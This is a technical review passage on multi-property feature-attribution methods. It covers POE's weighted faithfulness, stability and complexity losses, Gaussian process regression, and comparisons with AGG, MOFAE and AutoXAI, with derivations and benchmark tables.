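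The basic training loss rewards correct labels and agreement with sentences that people marked as evidence. Atanasova and colleagues added three terms. The faithfulness term rewards selections that preserve the prediction on their own and whose removal changes it. The data consistency term is a stability loss that penalises any change in the sentence scores when random words are hidden. The confidence indication term penalises explanations whose scores do not indicate how confident the model is.

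The experiments used three datasets: FEVER (checking claims against a document), MultiRC (judging answers to questions about a text) and Movies (classifying film reviews). The table gives agreement with the human-marked sentences as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The two baselines are a pipeline that selects one sentence before predicting the label, and an earlier supervised model by Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych.

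| Training | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline baseline | 88.0 | 41.6 | 71.7 |
| Earlier supervised model | 91.9 | 51.4 | 72.6 |
| Human evidence only | 93.9 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| With faithfulness | 93.3 | 78.6 | 74.9 |
| With data consistency | 94.4 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| With confidence indication | 93.8 | 78.1 | 74.3 |
| With all three | 94.3 | 79.6 | 74.4 |
| All three, no human evidence | 57.3 | 37.4 | 63.6 |

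The property losses add at most 1.3 points, so most of the improvement over the baselines comes from the model's design. Without human evidence, agreement is much lower. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the explanations have failed, since a model may use different sentences from the ones people would choose.

The losses had a clearer effect on the properties themselves. On FEVER, the selected sentences alone preserved the prediction in 97.4% of cases with the faithfulness loss and 85.1% without it. On MultiRC, hiding words changed the sentence scores by an average of 3.01 with the data-consistency loss and 7.83 without it. But even after training for faithfulness on FEVER, the sentences left out of the explanation preserved the prediction in 83.6% of cases. Some documents contain the same evidence more than once. The model also relies partly on the claim, from which alone it can predict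 the label with an F1 score of 75.6. Sentences selected from the document cannot show this reliance.

Atanasova and colleagues optimised faithfulness and stability together three years before POE. They added the loss terms without weights, so the balance between them depends on the scale of each term. Changing that balance would require retraining the model.

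## How can an explanation be optimised for several properties at once?

To optimise explanations for several properties, POE minimises a weighted sum of their losses. If the user knows all the inputs in advance, this is a standard optimisation problem, and in the simplest case a short formula gives the answer. If inputs arrive one at a time, POE must find a function that assigns an explanation to every possible input. It does this with Gaussian process regression, which covers fewer properties.

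### Pulling gradients towards their average

Suppose a lender wants to explain $N$ decisions together. Tadesse and colleagues call this the transductive setting. The lender calculates the model's gradient $g^{(n)}$ at each input, chooses the weights and solves for the scores. With gradient matching, average difference and a similarity of 1 for every pair of inputs, the total is

$$\lambda_F \sum_n \bigl\|w^{(n)} - g^{(n)}\bigr\|^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n,m} \bigl\|w^{(n)} - w^{(m)}\bigr\|^2.$$

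At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each explanation is zero. Writing $\bar w$ for the average explanation, this gives

$$2\lambda_F\bigl(w^{(n)} - g^{(n)}\bigr) + 4N\lambda_R\bigl(w^{(n)} - \bar w\bigr) = 0.$$

Adding these equations over all inputs removes the second term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The average explanation therefore equals the average gradient $\bar g$, and substituting it gives

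$$w^{(n)} = \bar g + \frac{\lambda_F}{\lambda_F + 2N\lambda_R}\,\bigl(g^{(n)} - \bar g\bigr).$$

Each explanation is the average gradient plus the input's own deviation from it, shrunk by a factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose two inputs with a single feature have gradients of 0 and 4, which average 2. If the weights sum to 1 and stability has a weight of 0.2, the factor is $0.8/(0.8 + 4 \times 0.2) = 0.5$. This halves each gradient's distance from the average, from 2 to 1, so the explanations are 1 and 3.

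| Stability weight $\lambda_R$ | Explanations | Gradient matching | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 4 | 0 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 and 3.65 | 0.24 | 21.84 |
| 0.2 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 and 2.4 | 5.12 | 1.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.88 and 2.12 | 7.09 | 0.11 |
| approaching 1 | 2 and 2 | 8 | 0 |

Every row is on the Pareto front, and varying the weight continuously traces the whole front. The ratio of the weights gives the rate at which one loss rises as the other falls. At a stability weight of 0.2, a further small cut in the average-difference loss raises the gradient-matching loss by a quarter as much, because $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$.

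The last row shows the limit as the stability weight approaches 1. At exactly 1, gradient matching no longer counts, so any two equal scores minimise the total. For example, scores of 0 and 0 minimise it, although their gradient-matching loss is 16.

A general result covers more than two losses. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), which balances a model's losses on different groups of people, states that minimising a weighted sum of the losses gives a point on the Pareto front. Conversely, if all the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts) and at least one is strictly convex (with no flat parts), choosing different weights can reach every point on the front or get arbitrarily close to it. POE's losses for fixed inputs meet these conditions as long as the similarities are not negative, because gradient matching is strictly convex and the other losses are then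 convex.

The formula also shows that the effect of a given weight depends on the number of inputs, because the faithfulness loss has $N$ terms and the stability loss has $N^2$. With two inputs, a stability weight of 0.2 halves the deviations. With 100 inputs, a weight of about 0.005 is enough to halve them, and a weight of 0.1 removes 96% of each deviation. Dividing each loss by its number of terms changes the factor to $\lambda_F/(\lambda_F + 2\lambda_R)$, which does not depend on $N$. Without this division, a user has to choose the weights again whenever the number of inputs changes.

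### Unequal similarities and other quadratic losses

Equal similarities pull every explanation towards the same average, however different the inputs are. With unequal similarities, the derivatives give a set of linear equations:

$$\Bigl(\lambda_F + 2\lambda_R \sum_m S_{nm}\Bigr) w^{(n)} = \lambda_F\, g^{(n)} + 2\lambda_R \sum_m S_{nm}\, w^{(m)}.$$

Each explanation is now a weighted average of the input's own gradient and the other inputs' explanations, with more weight on more similar inputs. For example, three inputs at positions 0, 1 and 2 have gradients of 0, 0 and 4, and both losses have the same weight. If all pairs have a similarity of 1, the explanations are 1.14, 1.14 and 1.71. The first two inputs get the same explanation, although only the second is next to the input with the gradient of 4. If neighbours have a similarity of 1 and the outer pair has a similarity of 0, the explanations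 are 0.76, 1.14 and 2.10.

Smoothness works the same way, with features in place of inputs. If all features are equally related, the smoothness loss pulls the scores within one explanation towards their average. In the lending example, applicant B has the gradient $(3, 1)$, whose average is 2. Weighting gradient matching and smoothness equally shrinks the deviations from this average by a factor of 5, which gives $(2.2, 1.8)$. In an image, where only nearby pixels are related, the effect is closer to a blur.

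Function matching is also quadratic, so it needs no new solver. The list of losses in the July 2025 version of the paper defines it correctly, but a later passage on how to optimise it repeats the gradient-matching formula by mistake. Function matching sets only one condition per input, $w \cdot x = f(x)$, so infinitely many scores satisfy it when there are several features. Another loss has to choose between them. With weight $\lambda_G$ on gradient matching and $\lambda_H$ on function matching, the best explanation of a single input is

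$$w = g + \frac{\lambda_H\,\bigl(f(x) - g \cdot x\bigr)}{\lambda_G + \lambda_H \|x\|^2}\; x.$$

For applicant B, equal weights give the scores $(1.71, 0.14)$. These predict 5.43 points instead of the true 5, while the gradient predicts 11. As the weight on gradient matching approaches zero, the scores approach $(1.62, 0.08)$, which LIME without an intercept also gives when it samples very close to the input.

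### Sparsity as a threshold

The complexity loss adds up the sizes of the scores. Combined with gradient matching, it can be minimised one score at a time:

$$\min_{w_i}\ \lambda_F (w_i - g_i)^2 + \lambda_C |w_i|.$$

For a positive score, the derivative is zero at $w_i = g_i - \lambda_C/(2\lambda_F)$. If the gradient is smaller than $\lambda_C/(2\lambda_F)$, this value would be negative, and the best score is zero. The same holds for negative gradients with the signs reversed, so

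$$w_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\max\!\left(|g_i| - \frac{\lambda_C}{2\lambda_F},\ 0\right).$$

With weights of 1/3 on faithfulness and 2/3 on complexity, the threshold is 1, and B's gradient $(3, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$. Savings drop out of the explanation, but the income score also falls from 3 to 2. Scores of $(3, 0)$ would be just as short and closer to the gradient. The income score shrinks because complexity is measured by the total size of the scores. LIME avoids this by refitting the weights of the selected features without the penalty.

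Adding stability can turn zeros into non-zero scores. For the two inputs with gradients of 0 and 4, equal weights on faithfulness and stability give scores of 1.6 and 2.4, so the feature gets a substantial score at the first input, where it has no local effect. Adding complexity with the same weight lowers the scores to 1.1 and 1.9, but neither reaches zero.

The three losses together have no general formula, because the absolute value has a kink at zero. Tadesse and colleagues remove the kink by introducing an extra unknown $\Delta_{nd}$ for each score:

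$$\min \sum_{n,d} \Delta_{nd} \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_{nd} \le w^{(n)}_d \le \Delta_{nd}.$$

Minimisation lowers each $\Delta_{nd}$ until it equals the absolute value of the score. The constraints are linear, so adding the other losses gives a quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, limit the number of features directly by allowing at most $k$ non-zero scores. They also require the scores $w$ to reproduce the model's output exactly at the input $x$, so that $w \cdot x = f(x)$. Among the scores that meet both constraints, they look for those that best predict the model's output at random neighbours of $x$. Each feature is a condition with the value +1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't. In their example, a model gives a borrower an interest rate of 8%, and the two-feature explanation assigns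 −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history.

The limit on features makes the problem much harder because the solver must choose among combinations of features. Koriche and colleagues use two solvers. Mixed integer programming searches the combinations systematically and can prove that its answer is the best for the sampled neighbours. It did so within seconds on small and medium-sized datasets but not on the largest. Iterative hard thresholding repeatedly adjusts the scores to reduce the error, then moves them to the nearest scores that meet both conditions. It was by far the fastest method and performed almost as well. Koriche and colleagues also measured how much the model's output varies among inputs with the same weighted sum $w \cdot z$. Both solvers consistently did better than LIME on this measure. LIME's explanations met the limit on features but did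 not reproduce the model's output at the input.

A limit of four features is easier to understand than a complexity weight of 0.3. But Koriche and colleagues' method explains each input separately, so it can't make explanations consistent across similar inputs.

### Limiting the largest difference

The maximum-difference loss also has a kink, wherever the most distant explanation changes from one input to another. POE handles it with one extra unknown per input:

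$$\min \sum_n \Delta_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bigl\|w^{(n)} - w^{(m)}\bigr\|^2 \le \Delta_n \ \text{ for all } n, m.$$

Each $\Delta_n$ must be at least the largest squared difference between explanation $n$ and any other, and minimising $\Delta_n$ makes the two equal. The number of constraints grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 100 inputs require 9,900 constraints.

The two stability losses often give similar explanations in small examples. For three inputs with gradients of 0, 1 and 4 and equal weights, the average-difference loss gives explanations of 1.43, 1.57 and 2.00, and the maximum-difference loss gives 1.38, 1.54 and 2.08. Tadesse and colleagues also report that POE gives similar explanations under alternative formulas for a property. That can't hold for every pair of formulas, since function matching and gradient matching disagree sharply about applicant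 B.

| Property added to gradient matching | Type of problem | How to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, smoothness or function matching | Quadratic, no constraints | Linear equations |
| Complexity, as total size of scores | Quadratic with linear constraints | Quadratic programming |
| Maximum difference | Quadratic with quadratic constraints | Convex solver that accepts such constraints |

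### Explaining inputs one at a time

A lender who explains each decision as it is made does not have the full set of inputs. In this inductive setting, the stability loss compares the explanations of all possible inputs, so the best explanation for one applicant depends on those for similar applicants, which depend on others in turn. POE therefore uses Gaussian process regression to find a function $E$ that gives every input $x$ an explanation $E(x)$.

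A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Wang (2020), in *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Processes Regression*, describes how it works. Before seeing any data, the user chooses a kernel $k(x, x')$, which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs should be related. A Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, makes values at nearby inputs similar and lets the relationship fade with distance. Observations then make some functions more probable than others. If the observations are noisy, the function doesn't have to pass through them. With a prior mean of zero, the average of the remaining functions at a new input $x_*$ is

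$$\mathbf{k}_*^\top \bigl(K + \sigma_n^2 I\bigr)^{-1} \mathbf{y},$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ lists the observations, $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance, $K$ contains the kernel values between observed inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ contains those between the new input and the observed ones.

In POE, the unknown function is the explanation, and the observations are the model's gradients at a set of reference inputs, which Tadesse and colleagues call inducing points. The gradients are exact, but POE treats them as noisy so that the explanation can depart from them to be more stable. POE also treats the prior mean as unknown, so the data can determine the level around which the explanations vary.

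Suppose the reference inputs are at 0 and 1, with gradients of 0 and 4. With a kernel length $\ell$ of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the explanations at the reference inputs are 1.44 and 2.56. A new input halfway between them gets an explanation of 2. An input at 10 also gets 2, because it is too far from both reference inputs for their individual gradients to affect it, so its explanation is just their average. POE doesn't use a new input's own gradient unless the user adds that input to the reference set, so the reference inputs have to cover the region where explanations are needed.

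The kernel length determines how far a gradient's influence extends. In an example from *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a Gaussian process with a length of 0.5 follows the observations closely, while one with a length of 5 is so smooth that it misses several of them. In the two-gradient example, a length of 5 makes the two explanations almost identical, at 1.96 and 2.04.

### What a negative similarity means

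The Gaussian process minimises a stability loss, but the similarity in that loss is not the kernel. Tadesse and colleagues set it to minus the inverse of the kernel, $s = -k^{-1}$. For inputs at 0, 1 and 2 and a Gaussian kernel of length 1, the kernel matrix and its inverse are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.61 & 0.14 \\ 0.61 & 1 & 0.61 \\ 0.14 & 0.61 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.83 & -1.52 & 0.67 \\ -1.52 & 2.84 & -1.52 \\ 0.67 & -1.52 & 1.83 \end{pmatrix}.$$

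The similarity is therefore 1.52 for neighbours and −0.67 for the outer pair. Because the second value is negative, that pair's term on its own lowers the loss when the explanations at 0 and 2 differ more.

The inputs at 0 and 2 have a kernel value of 0.14, so the Gaussian process still treats their explanations as slightly alike, not as opposites. An entry of the inverse describes how two values are related once all the others are known. If the explanation at 1 is known and the one at 0 is lower than expected, the one at 2 is probably higher than expected, because a smooth function tends to keep rising.

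The resulting loss penalises reversals more than steady change. The table compares two patterns of scores at the three inputs.

| Scores at 0, 1 and 2 | Loss with equal similarities | Loss with $s = -k^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (steady rise) | 12 | 0.69 |
| 0, 1, 0 (rise and fall) | 4 | 6.07 |

Equal similarities favour the second pattern, but the Gaussian process strongly favours the first. So a user who fills in a similarity table by judging how alike the inputs are and then switches to a Gaussian kernel changes what stability means.

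Not every plausible measure of closeness can be a kernel. The first version of the paper suggests a measure that equals 1 for inputs within a set distance and 0 otherwise. Suppose three inputs lie on a line, and that distance covers neighbours but not the outer pair. The explanation at the middle input would have to match both the others perfectly, yet those two would have to be unrelated. No Gaussian process can meet these conditions.

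### Why the Gaussian process solves the problem

According to Proposition 1 in the POE paper, the Gaussian process's most probable explanation function approaches the one that minimises the combined loss as the number of reference inputs goes to infinity. This assumes that the inputs are drawn uniformly from the input space and that the prior is uninformative about the mean.

For a model with one feature, let $e$ be the list of explanations at the reference inputs, $g$ the list of gradients, and $\mathbf{1}$ a list of ones. Averaging over the unknown mean replaces the inverse kernel $K^{-1}$ with

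$$P = K^{-1} - \frac{K^{-1}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top K^{-1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The most probable explanations then minimise $\|e - g\|^2 + e^\top P e$. The first term is gradient matching. Every row of $P$ sums to zero, so the second term depends only on differences between explanations:

$$e^\top P e = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{n,m} P_{nm}\,(e_n - e_m)^2.$$

This is an average-difference loss with similarity $-P/2$. The proof ends with an argument that $P$ approaches $K^{-1}$ as the number of reference inputs grows.

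The final step assumes that the row sums of $K^{-1}$ lie between the smallest and largest reciprocals of the row sums of $K$. This is false for the inputs at 0, 1 and 2, where those reciprocals are 0.45 and 0.57 but the middle row of $K^{-1}$ sums to −0.19. The proof also only shows that each entry of $P - K^{-1}$ becomes small, while the number of entries grows with the square of the number of inputs. If the kernel treats different inputs as unrelated, $K$ is the identity matrix, the similarity $-k^{-1}$ is zero for every pair, and POE's objective returns the plain gradients. The Gaussian process, with a noise variance of 1, still moves every explanation halfway to the average, however many inputs there are.

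The earlier steps don't depend on this argument. They show that the Gaussian process exactly minimises a mixture of faithfulness and stability for any number of reference inputs, but the similarity in that mixture differs from the one the paper names. For the three inputs above, the true similarity is 0.71 for neighbours and −0.06 for the outer pair. With several features, the shared mean also pulls the scores of different features towards each other, which the stability loss doesn't require.

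The statement of the proposition also leaves out the factor of ½ that appears in its proof, so a kernel built from the paper's formula gives stability half the intended weight. Doubling $\lambda_R$ corrects this.

### How POE performed

In the version published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, Tadesse and colleagues compare POE with SmoothGrad, LIME, and two methods that also handle several properties, AGG and MOFAE. Their main tests use functions of three features and score every method on the losses that POE minimises. If POE's solver works, no other method can do better in such a comparison, but the tests can still show how far the other methods are from the best available trade-offs.

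For most of the functions, POE was the only method that covered the whole front between gradient matching and average difference. These tests set all similarities to 1, so the shrinkage formula applies. If $V$ is the total squared deviation of the gradients from their average and $c$ is the shrinkage factor, the losses are $(1 - c)^2 V$ for gradient matching and $2Nc^2V$ for average difference. The front therefore has the same shape for every function and differs only in scale.

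POE's advantage over other methods depends on the function. On the sine, SmoothGrad shrinks the gradients towards zero, while POE shrinks them towards their average. That average is about −0.19 between −5 and 5, so the two explanations are close, and POE's gradient-matching loss is only about 8% lower at the same stability. The gap is much larger on the exponential, where noise makes SmoothGrad worse on both properties. POE also had the lowest losses on functions of five and seven features.

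Adding a complexity term to the objective lets POE optimise for sparsity as a third property. Tadesse and colleagues first fixed the weight on complexity and varied the trade-off between faithfulness and stability, then fixed the weight on stability and varied the trade-off between faithfulness and complexity. POE covered the trade-offs in both cases. The explanations from SmoothGrad and their version of LIME did not change, because neither method has a setting for complexity. When the stability weight is zero, applying the threshold rule at different levels gives POE's front between faithfulness and complexity.

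**Small neural networks.** The first version of the paper used networks with two hidden layers, and the revised version includes a network with one. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the gradient is the sum of a fixed vector for each active unit. With equal similarities, POE weights an active unit's vector by $c + (1 - c)p$ and an inactive unit's by $(1 - c)p$, where $p$ is the share of the inputs for which the unit is active. The income threshold in the lending model acts like a unit that is active for B but not for A, so $p = 0.5$. With $c = 1/3$, the income score is two-thirds of the unit's slope of 3 for B, or 2, and one-third of it for A, or 1. A's explanation thus includes part of an effect that isn't active at A's income. This makes the explanation more stable, but someone who reads only this explanation could conclude that a small raise would improve A's score.

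To test the inductive version, Tadesse and colleagues compared its total loss with the loss POE achieves when it has all the inputs in advance. The gap shrank roughly exponentially as they added reference inputs, both for the synthetic functions and for ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs to explain and up to 1,000 others as reference inputs. This shows that the Gaussian process approximates POE's own optimum well, but it doesn't test whether that optimum is a good explanation.

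The location of the reference inputs matters as well as their number. Tadesse and colleagues compared a shared set of inputs spread over the whole space with local inputs sampled around each new query. Local inputs did worse when they covered a region much narrower than the kernel length, because they missed inputs that the kernel treats as similar to the query. They did better once the region was about as wide as the kernel length, though the advantage faded as the region widened further. Local inputs require a new calculation for every query, while a shared set requires most of the calculation only once. The researchers recommend the shared set when queries cover the input space densely and local inputs when they don't, as with images.

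Tadesse and colleagues also produced maps explaining ResNet-50's output on individual photographs, using randomly altered copies of each photograph as reference inputs. They kept the faithfulness weight at 1 and varied the weights on stability and smoothness. Raising each weight changed the maps in a different way, which suggests that the "noise" people see in gradient maps is partly a lack of stability and partly a lack of smoothness. Tadesse and colleagues report that raising SmoothGrad's one setting, the noise level, improves stability but not smoothness.

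When the smoothness weight is zero and all similarities are equal, a very high stability weight makes every POE explanation equal to the average gradient over the altered copies, which is what SmoothGrad calculates. POE can also produce explanations between that average and the plain gradient, and it has a separate control for smoothness.

The finding about smoothness comes from maps of two photographs and probably doesn't hold for image networks in general. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's maps of a ReLU network were smoother than plain gradient maps. Averaging over noisy copies of the image removes speckle that differs from copy to copy, so it can smooth a map without comparing pixels. Speckle that appears in every copy remains, but POE's smoothness term can still reduce it.

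## How do the alternatives to a weighted objective compare?

POE searches every possible list of scores for the one with the lowest weighted loss, so no other method can beat it on that loss. AutoXAI chooses among the outputs of existing methods, AGG mixes those outputs, and MOFAE evolves a set of explanations without fixing any weights. ExpO and R2ET keep the explanation method and train a different model. AGG and MOFAE did worse than POE in Tadesse and colleagues' tests, but much of AGG's disadvantage came from the explanations it mixed. Training the model differently can improve both faithfulness and stability, often with no measurable loss of accuracy, but it requires control over the model.

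### Mixing existing explanations

AGG, which Decker and colleagues introduced, takes the explanations $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$ that $k$ methods give for one prediction and mixes them:

$$\phi^\omega = \sum_i \omega_i\, \phi^i, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1.$$

It looks for the weights $\omega_i$ that minimise a loss of the form

$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\|A\phi - b\|^2\bigr],$$

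where $A$ and $b$ are random. For infidelity, $A$ is the perturbation and $b$ is the actual change in output. The loss is quadratic in the weights, so AGG only has to solve a small quadratic program. With seven methods there are seven unknowns, while a search over all explanations of a 224-by-224 image has about 50,000. A user can also add several losses together with trade-off weights, as in POE.

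Different methods give scores on different scales, so AGG takes absolute values and divides each explanation by its largest score before mixing the explanations. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the mixture can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

Decker and colleagues prove that mixing reduces the loss by an amount that depends on how much the explanations disagree:

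$$Q(\phi^\omega) = \sum_i \omega_i\, Q(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i \omega_i \bigl\|A(\phi^i - \phi^\omega)\bigr\|^2\Bigr].$$

Suppose blurring part of an image lowers the output by 5 points, and two explanations predict drops of 4 and 8. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. An equal mixture predicts 6, for a squared error of 1, and a mixture with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 predicts the drop exactly. But if the predictions are 6 and 8, an equal mixture predicts 7, for a squared error of 4. That is better than the average of 5 but worse than the better explanation's error of 1.

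The theorem compares a mixture with the weighted average of its ingredients, so it doesn't guarantee that every mixture beats the best ingredient. The optimal mixture is never worse than the best ingredient on the samples that AGG uses to choose the weights, because AGG can put all the weight on one method.

The formula needs a correction for stability. Two different explanations that never change each have zero sensitivity, and so does any mixture of them, but the formula as written gives the mixture a negative sensitivity. This happens because, for stability, $b$ is the explanation at a neighbouring input, which differs between methods. The formula becomes correct if each explanation's change between the two inputs replaces $A\phi^i$. Mixing then helps when these changes partly cancel.

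Weights that suit the sampled perturbations may not suit new ones. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, weights chosen on $m$ samples give a loss within

$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

of the best achievable. The constant $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error that any sample can produce. With seven methods, 50 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is therefore almost four times the largest possible error, which makes it uninformative. It would take more than 770 samples to change that, so the case for using 50 rests on experiments.

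### What mixing gained on ImageNet

Decker and colleagues explained 500 ImageNet images for each of several networks. For each image, they chose the weights using 50 perturbations and tested them on 200 new ones. The table shows average sensitivity and infidelity, and lower is better for both. DeiT is a vision transformer.

| Explanation | VGG16, sensitivity | ResNet18, sensitivity | ResNet18, infidelity | DeiT, infidelity |
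|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.515 | 0.483 | 2.916 | 0.385 |
| Plain average of all methods | 0.596 | 0.529 | 2.928 | 0.449 |
| AGG for stability | 0.424 | 0.410 | 2.956 | 0.407 |
| AGG for faithfulness | 0.644 | 0.471 | 2.595 | 0.335 |
| AGG for both | 0.456 | 0.427 | 2.729 | 0.339 |

AGG beat the best single method by 18% on sensitivity for VGG16 and by 11% on infidelity for ResNet18 when it optimised the measure being compared. The plain average did worse than the best single method in all four columns, so the improvement came from choosing the weights.

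Optimising only faithfulness or only stability could harm the other. On VGG16, the mixture optimised for faithfulness was less stable than the plain average. On ResNet18, the mixture optimised for stability was slightly less faithful than SmoothGrad alone. Optimising both together kept most of the gain in each. However, the sensitivity and infidelity columns come from different sets of seven methods, so they don't describe the same mixtures.

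The gains carried over to measures similar to the optimised ones. On ResNet18, Decker and colleagues chose the weights for faithfulness by blurring parts of the image, then measured infidelity by setting pixels to zero. The mixture scored 2.82, against 3.14 for the best single method. Lower infidelity didn't mean that the mixture ranked pixels better, however, and the gains carried over less well to a test that removes the top-ranked pixels and measures the fall in the network's confidence, where a larger fall is better. Averaged over removals of 10% to 90% of the pixels, confidence fell by 9.50 for the mixture optimised for faithfulness, 9.57 for the plain average, 9.84 for the best single method and 10.37 for the mixture optimised for stability.

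The mixture's success on stability should be interpreted with care, because the mixture includes guided backpropagation, and a stability loss favours that method whether or not its scores depend on the model. Decker and colleagues suggest that a loss could also reward explanations for changing when the model's parameters are randomised. But this reward is subtracted from the loss, so the problem may no longer be convex, and a standard solver could miss the best weights.

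AGG also chooses new weights for every image, and in these experiments a method's weight often ranged from near 0 to near 1. The stability loss keeps the weights fixed while it perturbs the image. A user who reran AGG on a slightly altered image could get different weights, so the explanation could change more than the loss measures.

On four smaller image datasets, AGG again had the lowest loss on the measure it optimised, sometimes by a very small margin. On skin images, its average sensitivity was 0.389, compared with 0.390 for the best single method. The version that optimised both properties had slightly higher infidelity than the best single method on two of the datasets.

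Choosing the weights for faithfulness took about 1 second per image on a graphics processor, while choosing them for stability took 8 to 37 seconds. Using more than three methods helped little. On 100 images, average sensitivity fell from 0.52 with two methods to 0.43 with guided backpropagation as the third, and only to 0.41 with seven.

AGG can also mix versions of one method, so the user doesn't have to choose a setting in advance. Decker and colleagues mixed six versions of LIME that differed in their image segments and level of sparsity. AGG gave more weight to the sparser versions when the object in the photograph was small.

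### Mixtures and simplicity

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, had already proved that the average sensitivity of a mixture of methods is at most the weighted average of the methods' sensitivities. They concluded that the best mixture of two methods puts all its weight on the less sensitive one. That would minimise their upper bound, but not necessarily the sensitivity itself. If a small change in the input raises a score by 1 under one method and lowers it by 1 under the other, the score under an equal mixture doesn't change.

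Averaging explanations can make them more complex. For example, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each use one feature, but their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, divides the score equally between two. Bhatt and colleagues therefore also searched for mixtures with low entropy, aiming for ones simpler than the explanations they combine. For one image of a handwritten digit, they lowered the complexity score from 3.688 for the simplest single method to 3.208.

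Mixing explanations can bring entropy below that of the simplest one only if scores with opposite signs cancel. When all scores are non-negative, each feature's share in the mixture is a weighted average of its shares in the original explanations, and averaging shares never brings entropy below the lowest among the originals. AGG makes every score non-negative, so by this measure its mixtures can't be simpler than the simplest explanation they combine. POE's complexity term has no such limit and can remove features that every existing method includes.

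To improve stability, Bhatt and colleagues replaced an input's SHAP scores with an average of the SHAP scores of its nearest training examples, giving closer examples more weight. Average sensitivity fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on a census dataset and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records, although complexity rose from 2.33 to 2.61 on the hospital records. Bhatt and colleagues give no faithfulness scores for this method. Like POE's inductive version, it explains a new input using only other inputs, so it can miss behaviour specific to the new input.

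*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) combines feature rankings, taking complexity, faithfulness and stability into account together. Rankings avoid the problem of different units, but they don't show how much more one feature matters than another.

### Choosing from a set of explanations

MOFAE (Multi-Objective Feature Attribution Explanation) treats faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity as three separate objectives, so it doesn't need trade-off weights (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning*). It searches for good compromises with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate explanations, combines and randomly alters them to make new ones, and discards those that do badly. The algorithm favours candidates that no other candidate beats on every property. MOFAE produces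 a set of explanations spread along an approximate Pareto front.

Wang, Huang and colleagues compared MOFAE with six attribution methods on eight datasets. They report that it gave more faithful, less sensitive and less complex explanations, and a wider range of trade-offs. Wang, Huang and Yao (2024) suggest in a later summary, *Feature Attribution Explanation Based on Multi-Objective Evolutionary Learning*, that this range lets different stakeholders receive different explanations.

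A genetic algorithm can also find compromises that a weighted sum misses. Suppose three explanations have the following losses on two properties:

| Explanation | Faithfulness loss | Complexity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 |
| Simple | 10 | 0 |

The compromise is on the Pareto front because neither of the other two explanations beats it on both properties. But no choice of weights selects it. When the weights sum to 1, its weighted total is always 6, while at least one of the others has a total of 5 or less.

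This problem doesn't arise with POE's own losses for fixed inputs, because they are convex, so different weights can reach the whole front. It can arise if a user measures complexity by entropy or by the number of non-zero scores. MOFAE has an advantage in those cases because its genetic algorithm only needs to calculate the losses, which don't have to be convex or even smooth.

Nematzadeh et al. (2025) use a multi-objective genetic algorithm to explain image classifiers, which removes the need for several of LIME's settings.

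AutoXAI, which Cugny, Aligon and colleagues introduced in 2022, automatically selects an explanation method to suit a user's needs. Tadesse and colleagues object that such frameworks often tune the settings of existing methods and so inherit their limitations. For example, if the only candidate is SmoothGrad, no noise level will improve stability on the cubic. Automatic selection can still help someone who would otherwise use a method's default settings.

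### The comparison with POE

Tadesse and colleagues gave AGG six explanations to mix, three from SmoothGrad and three from LIME, with different settings. MOFAE started with the same six and another 100 from SmoothGrad. POE could use any scores.

For most of the synthetic functions, AGG covered only part of the front between faithfulness and stability, and its explanations of the cubic were clearly worse than POE's. On the cubic, SmoothGrad only adds a constant to every gradient, so no mixture of its explanations is more stable than the gradient itself. On the exponential, noise makes both properties worse, so at every trade-off weight AGG's best choice is the explanation with the least noise. Adding LIME makes little difference if its linear fit has an intercept, because LIME's scores then match SmoothGrad's with enough samples.

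AGG would have done much better with one more ingredient, an explanation that gives every input the average gradient. It could then have matched POE along the whole front by mixing just that explanation and the gradient. All pairs of inputs had equal similarity in these tests, so POE shrank each gradient towards the average, which is equivalent to mixing the two. For applicants A and B, whose income gradients are 0 and 3, an equal mixture gives income scores of 0.75 and 2.25, the same scores POE gives when it halves each gradient's distance from the average.

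AGG's poor results therefore reflect its inputs more than how it combines them. But a user has to know which inputs to supply, and in this case POE's solution identifies them. With unequal similarities or a complexity term, these two inputs would no longer be enough.

Tadesse and colleagues also used one set of weights for all inputs. If the weights could vary, AGG could make the cubic's explanations perfectly stable by using SmoothGrad with $\delta = 1$ at an input of 0 and the plain gradient at an input of 1. Both scores would then be 3, but the gradient-matching loss would be 9, still twice the lowest possible loss of 4.5.

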